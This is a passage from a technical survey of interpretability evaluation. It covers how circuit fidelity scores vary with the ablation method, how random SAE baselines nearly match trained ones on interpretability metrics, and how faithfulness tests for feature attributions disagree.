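These arguments support dividing by some baseline, but not necessarily by the damage from zeroing a layer. A ratio is comparable across layers only if its baseline means roughly the same thing at each. Zeroing the residual stream removes all information about the text, while zeroing one block's output leaves the rest of the model's information intact, so a score of 97% means something different in each case. Researchers can avoid much of this ambiguity by publishing the three losses. Readers can then see how much loss the SAE and the ablation each add, and anyone with access to the model can measure a milder baseline and recompute the ratio.

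## Circuit fidelity scores depend on how the rest of the network is switched off

Loss recovered depends on what replaces the activations at one layer. The same problem is larger for circuits, because researchers test a circuit by switching off almost everything else in the network, and they can do that in many ways.

A language model consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Later components can use what earlier ones add to the residual stream, so researchers can draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A circuit is a small part of this graph.

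### The indirect-object task

The most studied circuit in a language model is in GPT-2 small. It completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to ...". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

Kevin Wang and colleagues, who published the circuit in 2023, measured how much higher the model scores the right name than the wrong one. The score is a logit, the raw number a model gives a possible next token before converting these numbers into probabilities. If "Mary" has a logit of 18 and "John" has 14, the logit difference is 4.

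To isolate the circuit, they replaced the output of every attention head outside it with an average. They computed this average over sentences with the same wording but three unrelated names. It keeps what those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next, and removes the information about which name. The score is the share of the logit difference that remains:

$$\frac{\text{average logit difference with only the circuit intact}}{\text{average logit difference of the full model}}.$$

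A score of 100% means the circuit alone ranks "Mary" above "John" by the same margin as the full model does, and a negative score means it ranks "John" higher. The published circuit scored 87%.

### One circuit, many scores

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices involved in testing a circuit's faithfulness. They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. Then they retested the IOI circuit, changing one choice at a time.

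Ablating edges instead of nodes changed the score the most. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. That test leaves all the connections between the circuit's heads in place, including those that are not part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues also ablated these extra connections, the average score rose to nearly 150%, according to their forum post of the same title.

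Other changes lowered the score. One was resampling, which replaces a head's output with its output on a single other prompt instead of an average over many. Another was ignoring the word positions at which each head matters, which are part of the circuit's definition.

The score rose steadily with the number of sentences in the average, and about four were enough to reproduce the published 87%. Miller and colleagues suspect that an average over a few sentences still contains traces of particular names, which push the model toward particular wrong answers. The score was also higher for sentences that mention John first than for those that mention Mary first, like the example above.

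Miller and colleagues found similar problems in two other circuits. One completes the documentation of Python functions in a small four-layer model. In the original test, this circuit was right on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. Its score dropped sharply when they took word positions into account, although the same step had raised the IOI circuit's score.

The other circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Its accuracy fell to zero when resampling replaced averaging. Averaging removes the information about the sport, so a fully ablated model is right about 33% of the time, by chance. Resampling inserts activity from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, which pushes the model toward a wrong answer. The original researchers wanted to locate where the model recalls the sport, and ablating that part destroyed performance with either method, so the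 drop to zero does not refute their finding.

### Why a share can exceed 100%

Some components lower the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. Suppose the heads in a circuit add 6 to the logit difference and the rest of the model subtracts 2. The full model's logit difference is 4 and the circuit's is 6, so the circuit scores 150%. Since 100% is an exact match, this score is further from the full model's behavior than a score of 87%. Adding the opposing components to the circuit would bring the score down to 100%.

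Scores above 100% can also hide failures when they are averaged with scores below 100%. If the full model has a logit difference of 4 on each of two sentences, and the circuit has 2 on one and 6 on the other, the circuit scores 50% and 150%. The average is 100%, although the circuit is off by half the full model's value on each sentence. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit scored close to 100% on few individual sentences. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent.

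Such extreme values appear when the denominator is close to zero. If the full model barely prefers "Mary", with a logit difference of 0.01, and the circuit has a difference of 1, the score is 10,000%. The score also depends on whether you divide before or after averaging over sentences. Suppose the full model's differences on two sentences are 1 and 9, and the circuit's are 2 and 7. Averaging first gives 4.5/5, or 90%. Dividing first gives (200% + 78%)/2, or 139%, because the sentence on which the full model's preference was weaker now counts as much as the other. Dividing first also gave substantially higher scores on the IOI circuit.

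Many later studies use the same kind of ratio as loss recovered. The baseline is the full model's performance on a corrupted prompt that lacks the key clue, and the maximum is its performance on the original prompt. The denominator, maximum minus baseline, is small when the model does about equally well on both prompts. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) gives three examples from multiple-choice questions about marketing, with performance measured as the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones.

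| Full model | Full model, corrupted question | Circuit | Usual score | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

(The scores come from unrounded values.) In the second row, the model did better on the corrupted question than on the real one, so the denominator is negative. The circuit did even worse than the model on the real question, so its score is above 1.

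Wu and Barez propose the bounded score in the last column:

$$1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{\text{full} - \text{circuit}}{\text{full} - \text{corrupted}}\right|,\, 1\right).$$

It penalizes overshooting and undershooting equally and always lies between 0 and 1. But it still divides by the same small number, and cutting the score off at 0 can hide how far a circuit missed. The circuits in the first and third rows both score 0, although the first missed the model's performance by 0.14 and the third by 1.09.

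Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that most of the extreme scores on single prompts are harmless. They studied how GPT-2 small chooses between singular and plural verbs. On one sentence, a circuit of 31 edges missed the perfect score of 1 by 0.267, while a larger circuit missed it by about 80. The worst scores came from sentences where the full model's effect was close to zero, and the raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those sentences than on others.

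Division by small numbers does not explain every failure. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) compared the circuit's output probabilities with the full model's on each prompt using KL divergence, which has no denominator that can approach zero. They examined the prompts with the largest divergence and found that the IOI and Python circuits behaved unlike the full model even on ordinary prompts from their own tasks.

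### Benchmark scores and random circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of 2025 tests circuit-finding methods at a range of circuit sizes and plots the baseline-corrected score against size. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so a lower CMD is better. If a method's circuits score 0.5 over half of the range and 1.5 over the other half, its CPR is 1, the same as for circuits that match the model at every size. Its CMD is 0.5, whereas circuits that match the model at every size have a CMD of 0.

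The benchmark also fixes the corrupted prompts, so that competing methods are tested on the same ones. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a contest that used the benchmark, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD for Llama 3.1 models. CMD doesn't solve the averaging problem, because prompts at 50% and 150% still cancel out if researchers average performance over prompts before computing the curve. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) also objects that both summaries can rank a method whose larger circuits overshoot above one that already does well with small circuits, and proposes a summary that gives small circuits more weight.

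Another approach checks whether a circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) compares the circuit's answers with the model's answers instead of the correct ones, and reports agreement separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. A circuit that is more accurate than the full model, like the Python circuit, then loses points where its answers differ from the model's.

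Researchers also compare circuits with random ones of the same size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits and compared each with 100 random sets of the same number of edges. Every circuit beat all of its random counterparts. This test is fairly easy to pass, because randomly chosen edges may not form a path from input to output.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed circuits from models instead of isolating them, and compared the damage with that from removing random sets of the same number of heads and MLP blocks. For most of their six tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random set. But removing a different task's circuit did nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. On average, accuracy fell only 0.7 percentage points less with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 points less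 with another. Removing a circuit to disable one behavior would therefore probably damage others. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but the neurons varied greatly from one example to the next.

### Many circuits for one computation

A high score doesn't show that a circuit is the only one that would score well. Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which the model reads a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must predict D. They extracted circuits from five Pythia models, varying only how common the tokens in the sequences were in the training data.

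In the largest model, two circuits for tokens of different frequency shared on average only 37% of their combined edges. Two circuits for tokens of the same frequency shared little more, 39%, even though they worked equally well on each other's test data. In all but the smallest model, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five frequency conditions recovered 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits are interchangeable versions of one computation.

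Wu, Tonin and Cevher also found that differently worded sentences about the same verb task led to circuits with almost no edges in common, and concluded that a complete circuit for a task may not exist. Low overlap is weak evidence for that conclusion if different circuits can do the same job. However, Makou and colleagues did not vary the wording, and Wu and colleagues also describe a case in which an intervention based on one sentence's circuit had the opposite effect on another sentence.

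Makou and colleagues also found that, in the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions gave 12% accuracy on their own. Accuracy rose to about 97% when the test kept every outgoing connection of the components involved. In the IOI circuit, extra connections had lowered the score. Keeping extra connections can therefore raise or lower a circuit's score, depending on whether they help or hinder the task.

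The type of ablation also affected the evidence for specialization. Under resample ablation, edges that appeared for only one frequency band helped that band slightly more than the others. This advantage disappeared under zero ablation and was not significant under mean ablation. The zero-ablation result is hard to interpret because it reduced the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, which left little room for a difference to appear.

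### Different ablations ask different questions

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation helps define the task, and they do not conclude that all researchers should use the same one. Replacing a head's output with zeros removes everything it contributes, so a circuit that passes this test has to determine both that a name should come next and which name. An average over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to select the name. The choice of sentences to average over also helps define the task. A commenter on the forum post suggested that an average over general web text would work as well as zeros for the broader task, and its authors agreed.

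Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes what proportion of the tokens so far are the letter x. One edge carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Resampling preserves that information and zeroing removes it, so the circuit needs the edge only when ablation uses zeros. An earlier study had tested three circuit-finding algorithms based on resampling against a reference circuit defined with zeros, and none fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both and had all three algorithms ablate edges, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

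The choice between averages and resampling is harder to settle this way because both remove the details of the original prompt, but they can still give different results. Suppose an outside component outputs 1 on half of the reference prompts and −1 on the other half, and a later layer squares this value. With averaging, the later layer receives 0 and computes 0, which it would not do on any of the reference prompts. With resampling, it receives 1 or −1 and always computes 1. But resampling can introduce a particular wrong answer, as it did in the sports circuit.

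*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were much easier to get when activity in the rest of the network was replaced with activity from other prompts rather than with averages, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying, so the paper used averages. It also reports that its circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activity from inputs the proposed explanation treats as equivalent.

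Changing the ablation method after finding a circuit can reduce its fidelity score to zero. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits by replacing activity in the rest of the network with activity from corrupted prompts, then tested some of them using average activity instead. In that test, circuits for the Python task scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The paper therefore limits its claims to the ablation it used and does not claim that the circuits would work with everything else set to zero.

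Some results depend less on the ablation method. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads in GPT-2 small by how likely they are to act as backups, which take over when other heads fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its ranking scored between 0.94 and 0.97 whether the ablation used zeros, averages, resampled values or random noise. A simpler ranking, based on ablating one head at a time, varied from 0.60 to 0.75.

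## Interpretability scores that random baselines nearly match

An auditor can use an SAE only if its latents represent something a person can understand, even if the SAE preserves the model's outputs perfectly. SAEs often have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers ask a language model to describe them and then score the descriptions. The average score can stay high when parts of the SAE are random, and even when the SAE is trained on the activations of a network with random weights.

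### How a language model scores a description

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical version of the procedure:

1. Pick a latent and collect up to 15 passages of text on which it is most active.
2. Ask a language model (GPT-4o-mini) for a short description of what they have in common, such as "math expressions".
3. Assemble 100 new passages, 50 that activate the latent to varying degrees and 50 random ones that do not.
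4. Give a second copy of the language model only the description, and ask it which passages activate the latent.
5. Record the share of correct answers, which is 0.5 for guessing.

The score is an average over 200 randomly chosen latents per SAE. Each description describes the latent's activity on text. The score does not take into account the latent's decoder direction, which is what the latent adds to the reconstruction, or test whether later layers use that direction.

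The decoder direction matters for steering, which means adding that direction to a model's activations to push the output toward a concept. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared interpretability scores with steering success across 90 SAEs. The rank correlation was 0.30, so in a random pair of SAEs, the one with the higher interpretability score also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation disappeared when they used only the latents that steered best.

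### Recovering 3,200 known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from features they chose themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and computed each activation as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i,$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. About 20 features were active at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, which matched the data exactly.

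They tested four designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for every input, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of inputs, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka uses nested dictionaries. The table gives the share of features that had a closely matching latent:

| Design | All features equally common | Frequencies vary widely |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
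| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

Explained variance did little to reveal the failures. When all features were equally common, the three failing designs explained about 67% of the variance, even though only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When feature frequencies varied, all four designs explained about 71%.

One reason random baselines can score nearly as well is that a large dictionary can approximate activations without containing the right directions. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it. That direction alone accounts for about 12% of the vector's squared length, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) can use twenty directions.

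A second reason is that feature frequencies varied widely, from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000, so the most common 8% of features accounted for about 55% of all feature activity. An SAE can therefore explain much of the variance while missing nearly all the rare features, and almost all the latents that did match a feature matched one of the most common ones. A feature behind a rare dangerous behavior would be among those that these SAEs missed.

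Real features, unlike those in this test, are probably not independent. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with 16,384 features, some of them correlated and some hierarchical, as when a feature for golden retrievers can be active only if the one for dogs is. Matryoshka SAEs recovered its features best despite poor reconstruction, while a type that selects latents one at a time reconstructed well without learning the true features. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark, TopK recovered features best and Matryoshka worst. The first comparison did not include TopK, and the two teams trained their SAEs and measured recovery differently. They disagree about which design is best, but both found that reconstruction is a poor guide to recovery.

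### SAEs with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues replaced the missing list of features with a comparison. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, along with three baselines in which part of the SAE had to stay random:

| Baseline | What stays random | What training can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | The direction each latent adds | When each latent is active |
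| Soft-frozen decoder | Each direction keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start | When each latent is active, and its direction within that limit |
| Frozen encoder | The direction each latent responds to | How strong a response activates it, and the direction it adds |

In the main comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, and fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. On sparse probing, the baselines scored 0.69 and the trained SAEs scored 0.72. Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately a classifier can sort the texts using only that latent.

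The baselines scored 0.73 on causal editing, against 0.72. This test replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at leaving the others alone.

No single baseline produced all of these scores. The table shows averages over three training runs of the BatchTopK design:

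| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for editing from the soft-frozen one. Guessing gets 0.5 on probing. An edit that changed nothing would also get about 0.5 on causal editing, because it would fail the first half of the task and succeed at the second, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is close to what no edit would score. On a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, every SAE, trained or not, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the match between them there is uninformative.

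When the decoder is frozen with random directions, the encoder can still learn to activate a latent on, for example, expressions of time. A high interpretability score for this baseline shows that latents can score well without learned decoder directions, but their activity may still follow patterns the encoder learned in training.

The frozen encoder is the stricter test of interpretability scores, because its random weights determine what each latent responds to. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. Even if all of those scored 1 and the rest scored 0.7, the average would be about 0.79, so the headline 0.87 must come from a baseline with a trained encoder. Still, nearly a third of latents with random response directions received fairly accurate descriptions.

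The soft-frozen decoder leaves more room for learning than its name suggests. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction and $f$ a feature direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The direction

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

also has length 1. It satisfies the limit, since its cosine with $r$ is 0.8, but its cosine with the feature is 0.6. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with a given feature, and the best of 73,728 random directions would reach about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any soft-frozen latent being able to point exactly at a given feature is below $10^{-315}$. But a latent can learn a good deal about a feature without pointing exactly at it.

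Tightening the limit on decoder movement to a cosine of 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a feature, lowered explained variance to 0.69 and probing to 0.64, but editing only to 0.68. Most of the editing score therefore remains when the decoder can move only a little, though the encoder was free to learn throughout. The test also trains the selection of latents to swap, so it can find a combination that works even if no single latent represents a country.

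Overall, the random baselines came close to fully trained SAEs but did not match them. Across models, layers and designs, fully trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each variant had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the two perform equally well.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured how much such scores vary when researchers rerun the evaluation on the same SAE. Scores from two single runs must differ by at least 0.016 for interpretability, or 0.035 for single-latent probing, for the difference to be reliable. So the interpretability gap of 0.03 is probably real, but a probing gap of the same size could be noise if it came from single runs.

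Two other SAEBench scores measure how selectively researchers can remove a concept by ablating latents. These had a worse problem, since with 500 latents ablated, both fell as training went on. The most reliable score Chanin tested was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of current evaluation, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new design also train the three baselines and report the gap on each score separately.

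### Transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on them normally. In some versions they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and in another they used the model as it was before training. As a control, they kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random input vector each time it appeared, so the model received no consistent information about the text.

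The judge saw passages with some tokens highlighted and decided from the description whether those tokens activate the latent. The score was the probability that the judge rates a correct example above an incorrect one. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. In small models, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained ones, so the failure does not occur in every model.

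Heap and colleagues suggest that the latents reflect structure in the text. Suppose a token's input vector is $x = Dz + e$, where $z$ lists a few active features out of many, the columns of $D$ are their directions and $e$ is a little noise. A random layer with weights $W$ turns this into

$$Wx = (WD)z + We.$$

$z$ is unchanged even though the directions have changed, so an SAE may still be able to recover it. If one entry of $z$ records that the current word is "file", a latent in the random network can track that word, and describing the latent that way is correct. Random layers may also make activations sparser than their inputs. Small experiments supported both ideas, and Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more.

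They allow that SAEs may learn more from trained transformers than from randomized ones, and they looked for a difference by using entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. A latent active on only one token has an entropy of 0, while equal activity on eight tokens gives 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed lower in randomized ones, so many latents in the randomized models probably respond to just one or a few tokens. High entropy alone does not show that a latent is abstract, because the control with meaningless inputs also had consistently high entropy.

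Researchers made the same point in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One commenter argued that single-token latents are the easiest to describe because "activates on this token" is a simple rule for a language model to apply. The discussion also quotes a check published in 2023, in which Anthropic researchers trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights and found many single-token latents. Other latents activated on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable kinds of text, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for them.

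### Descriptions that are too broad

Latents of the second kind could still get good scores, because the usual tests barely penalize a description for being too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that is active on pets and is tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Description | Share of activating pictures that fit the description | Share of fitting pictures that activate the unit | Overlap divided by union |
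|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall does not distinguish "pet" from "animal", and precision does not distinguish it from "dog". Of the three scores, only intersection over union (IoU) identifies "pet" as the right answer.

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests for any score. Both start with a correct description, recorded as a list of the inputs that fit it. The first test randomly removes half of the inputs, which makes the description too narrow. The second adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, which makes the description too broad. A sound score should drop by at least 0.001 in each test, on a scale from 0 to 1. Five of 18 scores passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve.

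The scores used in the two studies of random baselines are close to ones that failed. A test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages estimates balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each group. Balanced accuracy failed the test with extra inputs, as did the area under the ROC curve, which Heap and colleagues used. Rare activation is the main cause. Suppose a latent is active on one passage in 1,000, and the description covers all of those passages plus some others:

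| Passages the description covers | Balanced accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right ones | 1.0000 | 1.00 |
| Twice as many | 0.9995 | 0.50 |
| Ten times as many | 0.9955 | 0.10 |
| A hundred times as many | 0.9505 | 0.01 |

A description a hundred times too broad still scores 0.95, because random passages rarely fit it. A latent active on an arbitrary 1% of computer code could therefore score well with the description "computer code". This may partly explain why random baselines score so highly, though neither study repeated its comparison with one of the five passing scores.

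Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the scores on units whose function they knew, such as the output units of image classifiers, and checked whether correct descriptions ranked above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, with 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.80 for balanced accuracy. Its result fell to 0.66 when they calculated correlation from a sample in which half the inputs were the most strongly activating ones, a common way to save money.

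### Tests that separate trained from untrained

A test can also compare an SAE's latents with labels that people have given to the data. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, using labels for pictures, such as the colors and patterns of a bird's plumage. They compared SAEs trained on the activations of image models with an untrained SAE and with random activations.

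The untrained SAE beat the trained ones on CKNNA, an existing nearest-neighbor variant of CKA that measures whether images close together in the original activations stay close together in the SAE. This is probably because random projections into many dimensions roughly preserve distances, while training for sparsity can distort them. Preserving neighbors, though a reasonable goal, does not make individual latents meaningful. A score for how consistently each latent responds to similar images also failed to separate the three cases.

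Klotz and colleagues propose two scores that separate trained SAEs from untrained ones. The first, MATCHScore, finds up to three latents for each human label and uses F1 to measure how well their combined activity predicts the label. An untrained SAE scores higher with a larger dictionary, since more of its latents match a label by chance. To compare SAEs of different sizes, they subtract the untrained SAE's score.

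The second, TAPAScore, uses pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a bird whose plain breast has become spotted. The score is the net share of pairs in which the latents for the new attribute switch on, plus the net share in which the latents for the old attribute switch off. If these shares are 40% and 30%, the score is 0.7. The untrained SAE and the random activations both scored close to zero.

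The two scores sometimes conflicted. On the bird pictures, larger TopK dictionaries matched the labels better, but beyond a modest size their latents responded less reliably to the edits. Some of the matches may therefore have depended on things that appear alongside an attribute, such as the background. Both scores cover only concepts that people have labeled, and Klotz and colleagues tested them only on image models.

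Researchers can compare SAEs from different training runs without labels. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that, for a small transformer trained on arithmetic, SAE reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, while the similarity between dictionaries from different runs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, to 2.4 times the level for random dictionaries. In Pythia-410M, it reached more than four times the random level. An SAE can therefore keep learning reproducible directions long after its reconstruction score has leveled off. But EleutherAI found that more than 30% of the latents in a dictionary of 131,000 had no counterpart in a second run, even by a lenient standard. Agreement between runs also doesn't show that the model uses a direction, since two SAEs could learn the same single-token latents from a random network.

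## Fidelity tests for explanations of single outputs disagree

A description of an SAE latent covers the latent's activity on all kinds of text, but people affected by a model usually want to know why it produced a particular output. If a bank's model refuses someone a loan, for example, a feature attribution scores how much each feature of the application, such as debt or missed payments, contributed to the refusal. A selected rationale is a short list of the features that mattered, often the ones with the highest attributions.

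Researchers call an explanation of a single output faithful if it accurately represents the model's behavior on the corresponding input. They have proposed many tests of faithfulness, and two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders even when every measurement is exact.

### Three tests of one refusal

Let $s(x)$ be the probability of refusal that the model gives to application $x$. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three established tests, all of which change the application and record how $s$ responds. For a rationale $R$,

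$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(\text{only } R).$$

A high comprehensiveness score is good, because it means that the refusal depended on the listed features. A low sufficiency score is good, because it means that those features are enough to produce the refusal. For a list of attributions $\phi$, infidelity is the average squared error when the attributions predict what a change $I$ to the features will do:

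$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(\phi \cdot I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\right].$$

In an invented example, two credit bureaus report the same missed payments for an applicant who also has high debt. Without any of these problems, the probability of refusal would be 0.1. Missed payments add 0.6, whether one bureau or both report them. High debt adds 0.2, so this applicant's probability of refusal is 0.9. Removing a feature means replacing its value with that of an applicant without the problem.

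| Rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Both bureau reports | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
| First report and debt | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |

The list of both reports does better on comprehensiveness, because the other report still causes the refusal when only one is removed. But the second report adds nothing to the first, so the list with debt does better on sufficiency.

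Infidelity can rank two sets of attributions in opposite orders, depending on how many features the test removes at a time. Removing either report alone changes nothing. If the test removes one feature at a time, attributions of 0 for each report and 0.2 for debt therefore have a perfect infidelity of 0, although the missed payments account for most of the probability of refusal. Attributions of 0.3 for each report and 0.2 for debt score worse, at 0.06. If the test removes two features at a time, the second set scores better, at 0.06 against 0.12 for the first.

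Shanklin and colleagues prove that all three tests can conflict at once. In their four-feature example, each test ranks a different explanation first.

### Altered inputs unlike the training data

The altered loan applications are all plausible, but a photograph with most of its pixels missing looks like nothing in an image classifier's training data. If the classifier's score drops, the missing pixels may have been important, or the damage may simply have confused the model. (Ablating components inside a network creates the same ambiguity.)

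In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested an ImageNet classifier that was 76.7% accurate on intact images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average color, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the loss came from the unfamiliar inputs rather than missing information.

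The remove and retrain (ROAR) test deletes the pixels with the highest attributions from every training and test image, then trains a new network from scratch. The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the attribution method scores. ROAR was tested on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features were informative. Without retraining, a ranking that deliberately put the informative features last still seemed to identify important features. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone, which correctly showed that the ranking was useless.

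On real images, three popular attribution methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine attributions from many noisy copies of an image did much better.

Retraining creates new problems. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the attributions explain, and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant feature is gone. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as clues, such as a bird-shaped hole where a bird was removed.

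Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before using them to delete pixels. This improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring can't add information about the model. Blurring probably helps because the deleted pixels then form connected patches, which hide more of an object than scattered pixels do. On photographs of birds, deleting a random half of the pixels left a retrained network 71% accurate, while deleting one random rectangle of the same area left it 28% accurate.

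Song and colleagues also prove the point with an example of two random bits, where the correct label always equals the first bit. An attribution that accurately identifies which bit a model relies on will sometimes mark the second. A rule that marks the first bit for every model gets a better ROAR score, because deleting that bit destroys all information about the label. ROAR can therefore favor features that are informative in the data over features that the model uses. This bias may also have helped the two successful methods in the original study, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that those methods tended to remove whole objects.

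Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined fidelity tests that don't retrain the model, using methods psychologists developed to check whether questionnaires are reliable. They treated each image as a judge that ranked four attribution methods and an edge detector, and measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The highest value they found was 0.48, and researchers often consider anything below 0.65 unreliable. Average scores were therefore a poor guide to which method would score best on the next image.

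Deleting the most relevant pixels first and deleting the least relevant first should favor the same methods, but the two procedures gave opposite rankings. The edge detector, which does not use the model, ranked best when the least relevant pixels were deleted first. Tomsett and colleagues studied one small network on one dataset, and they present the results as showing only that such tests can be unreliable.

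### Three choices inside every test

Shanklin and colleagues offer an explanation for these disagreements. They break a test into the comparisons it makes, a rule for judging each comparison, and a way to combine the judgments:

$$\text{faithfulness of } e = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\,[\ell(\omega)].$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, $\nu$ determines which altered inputs $\omega$ to compare with the original, $\ell$ is the rule and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results. They rewrote eight published tests in this form, including these four:

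| Test | Comparisons | Rule for each comparison | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Features altered at random | Squared error of the predicted change | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features removed | Actual drop, paired with the sum of the attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | Larger drop is better | None needed |
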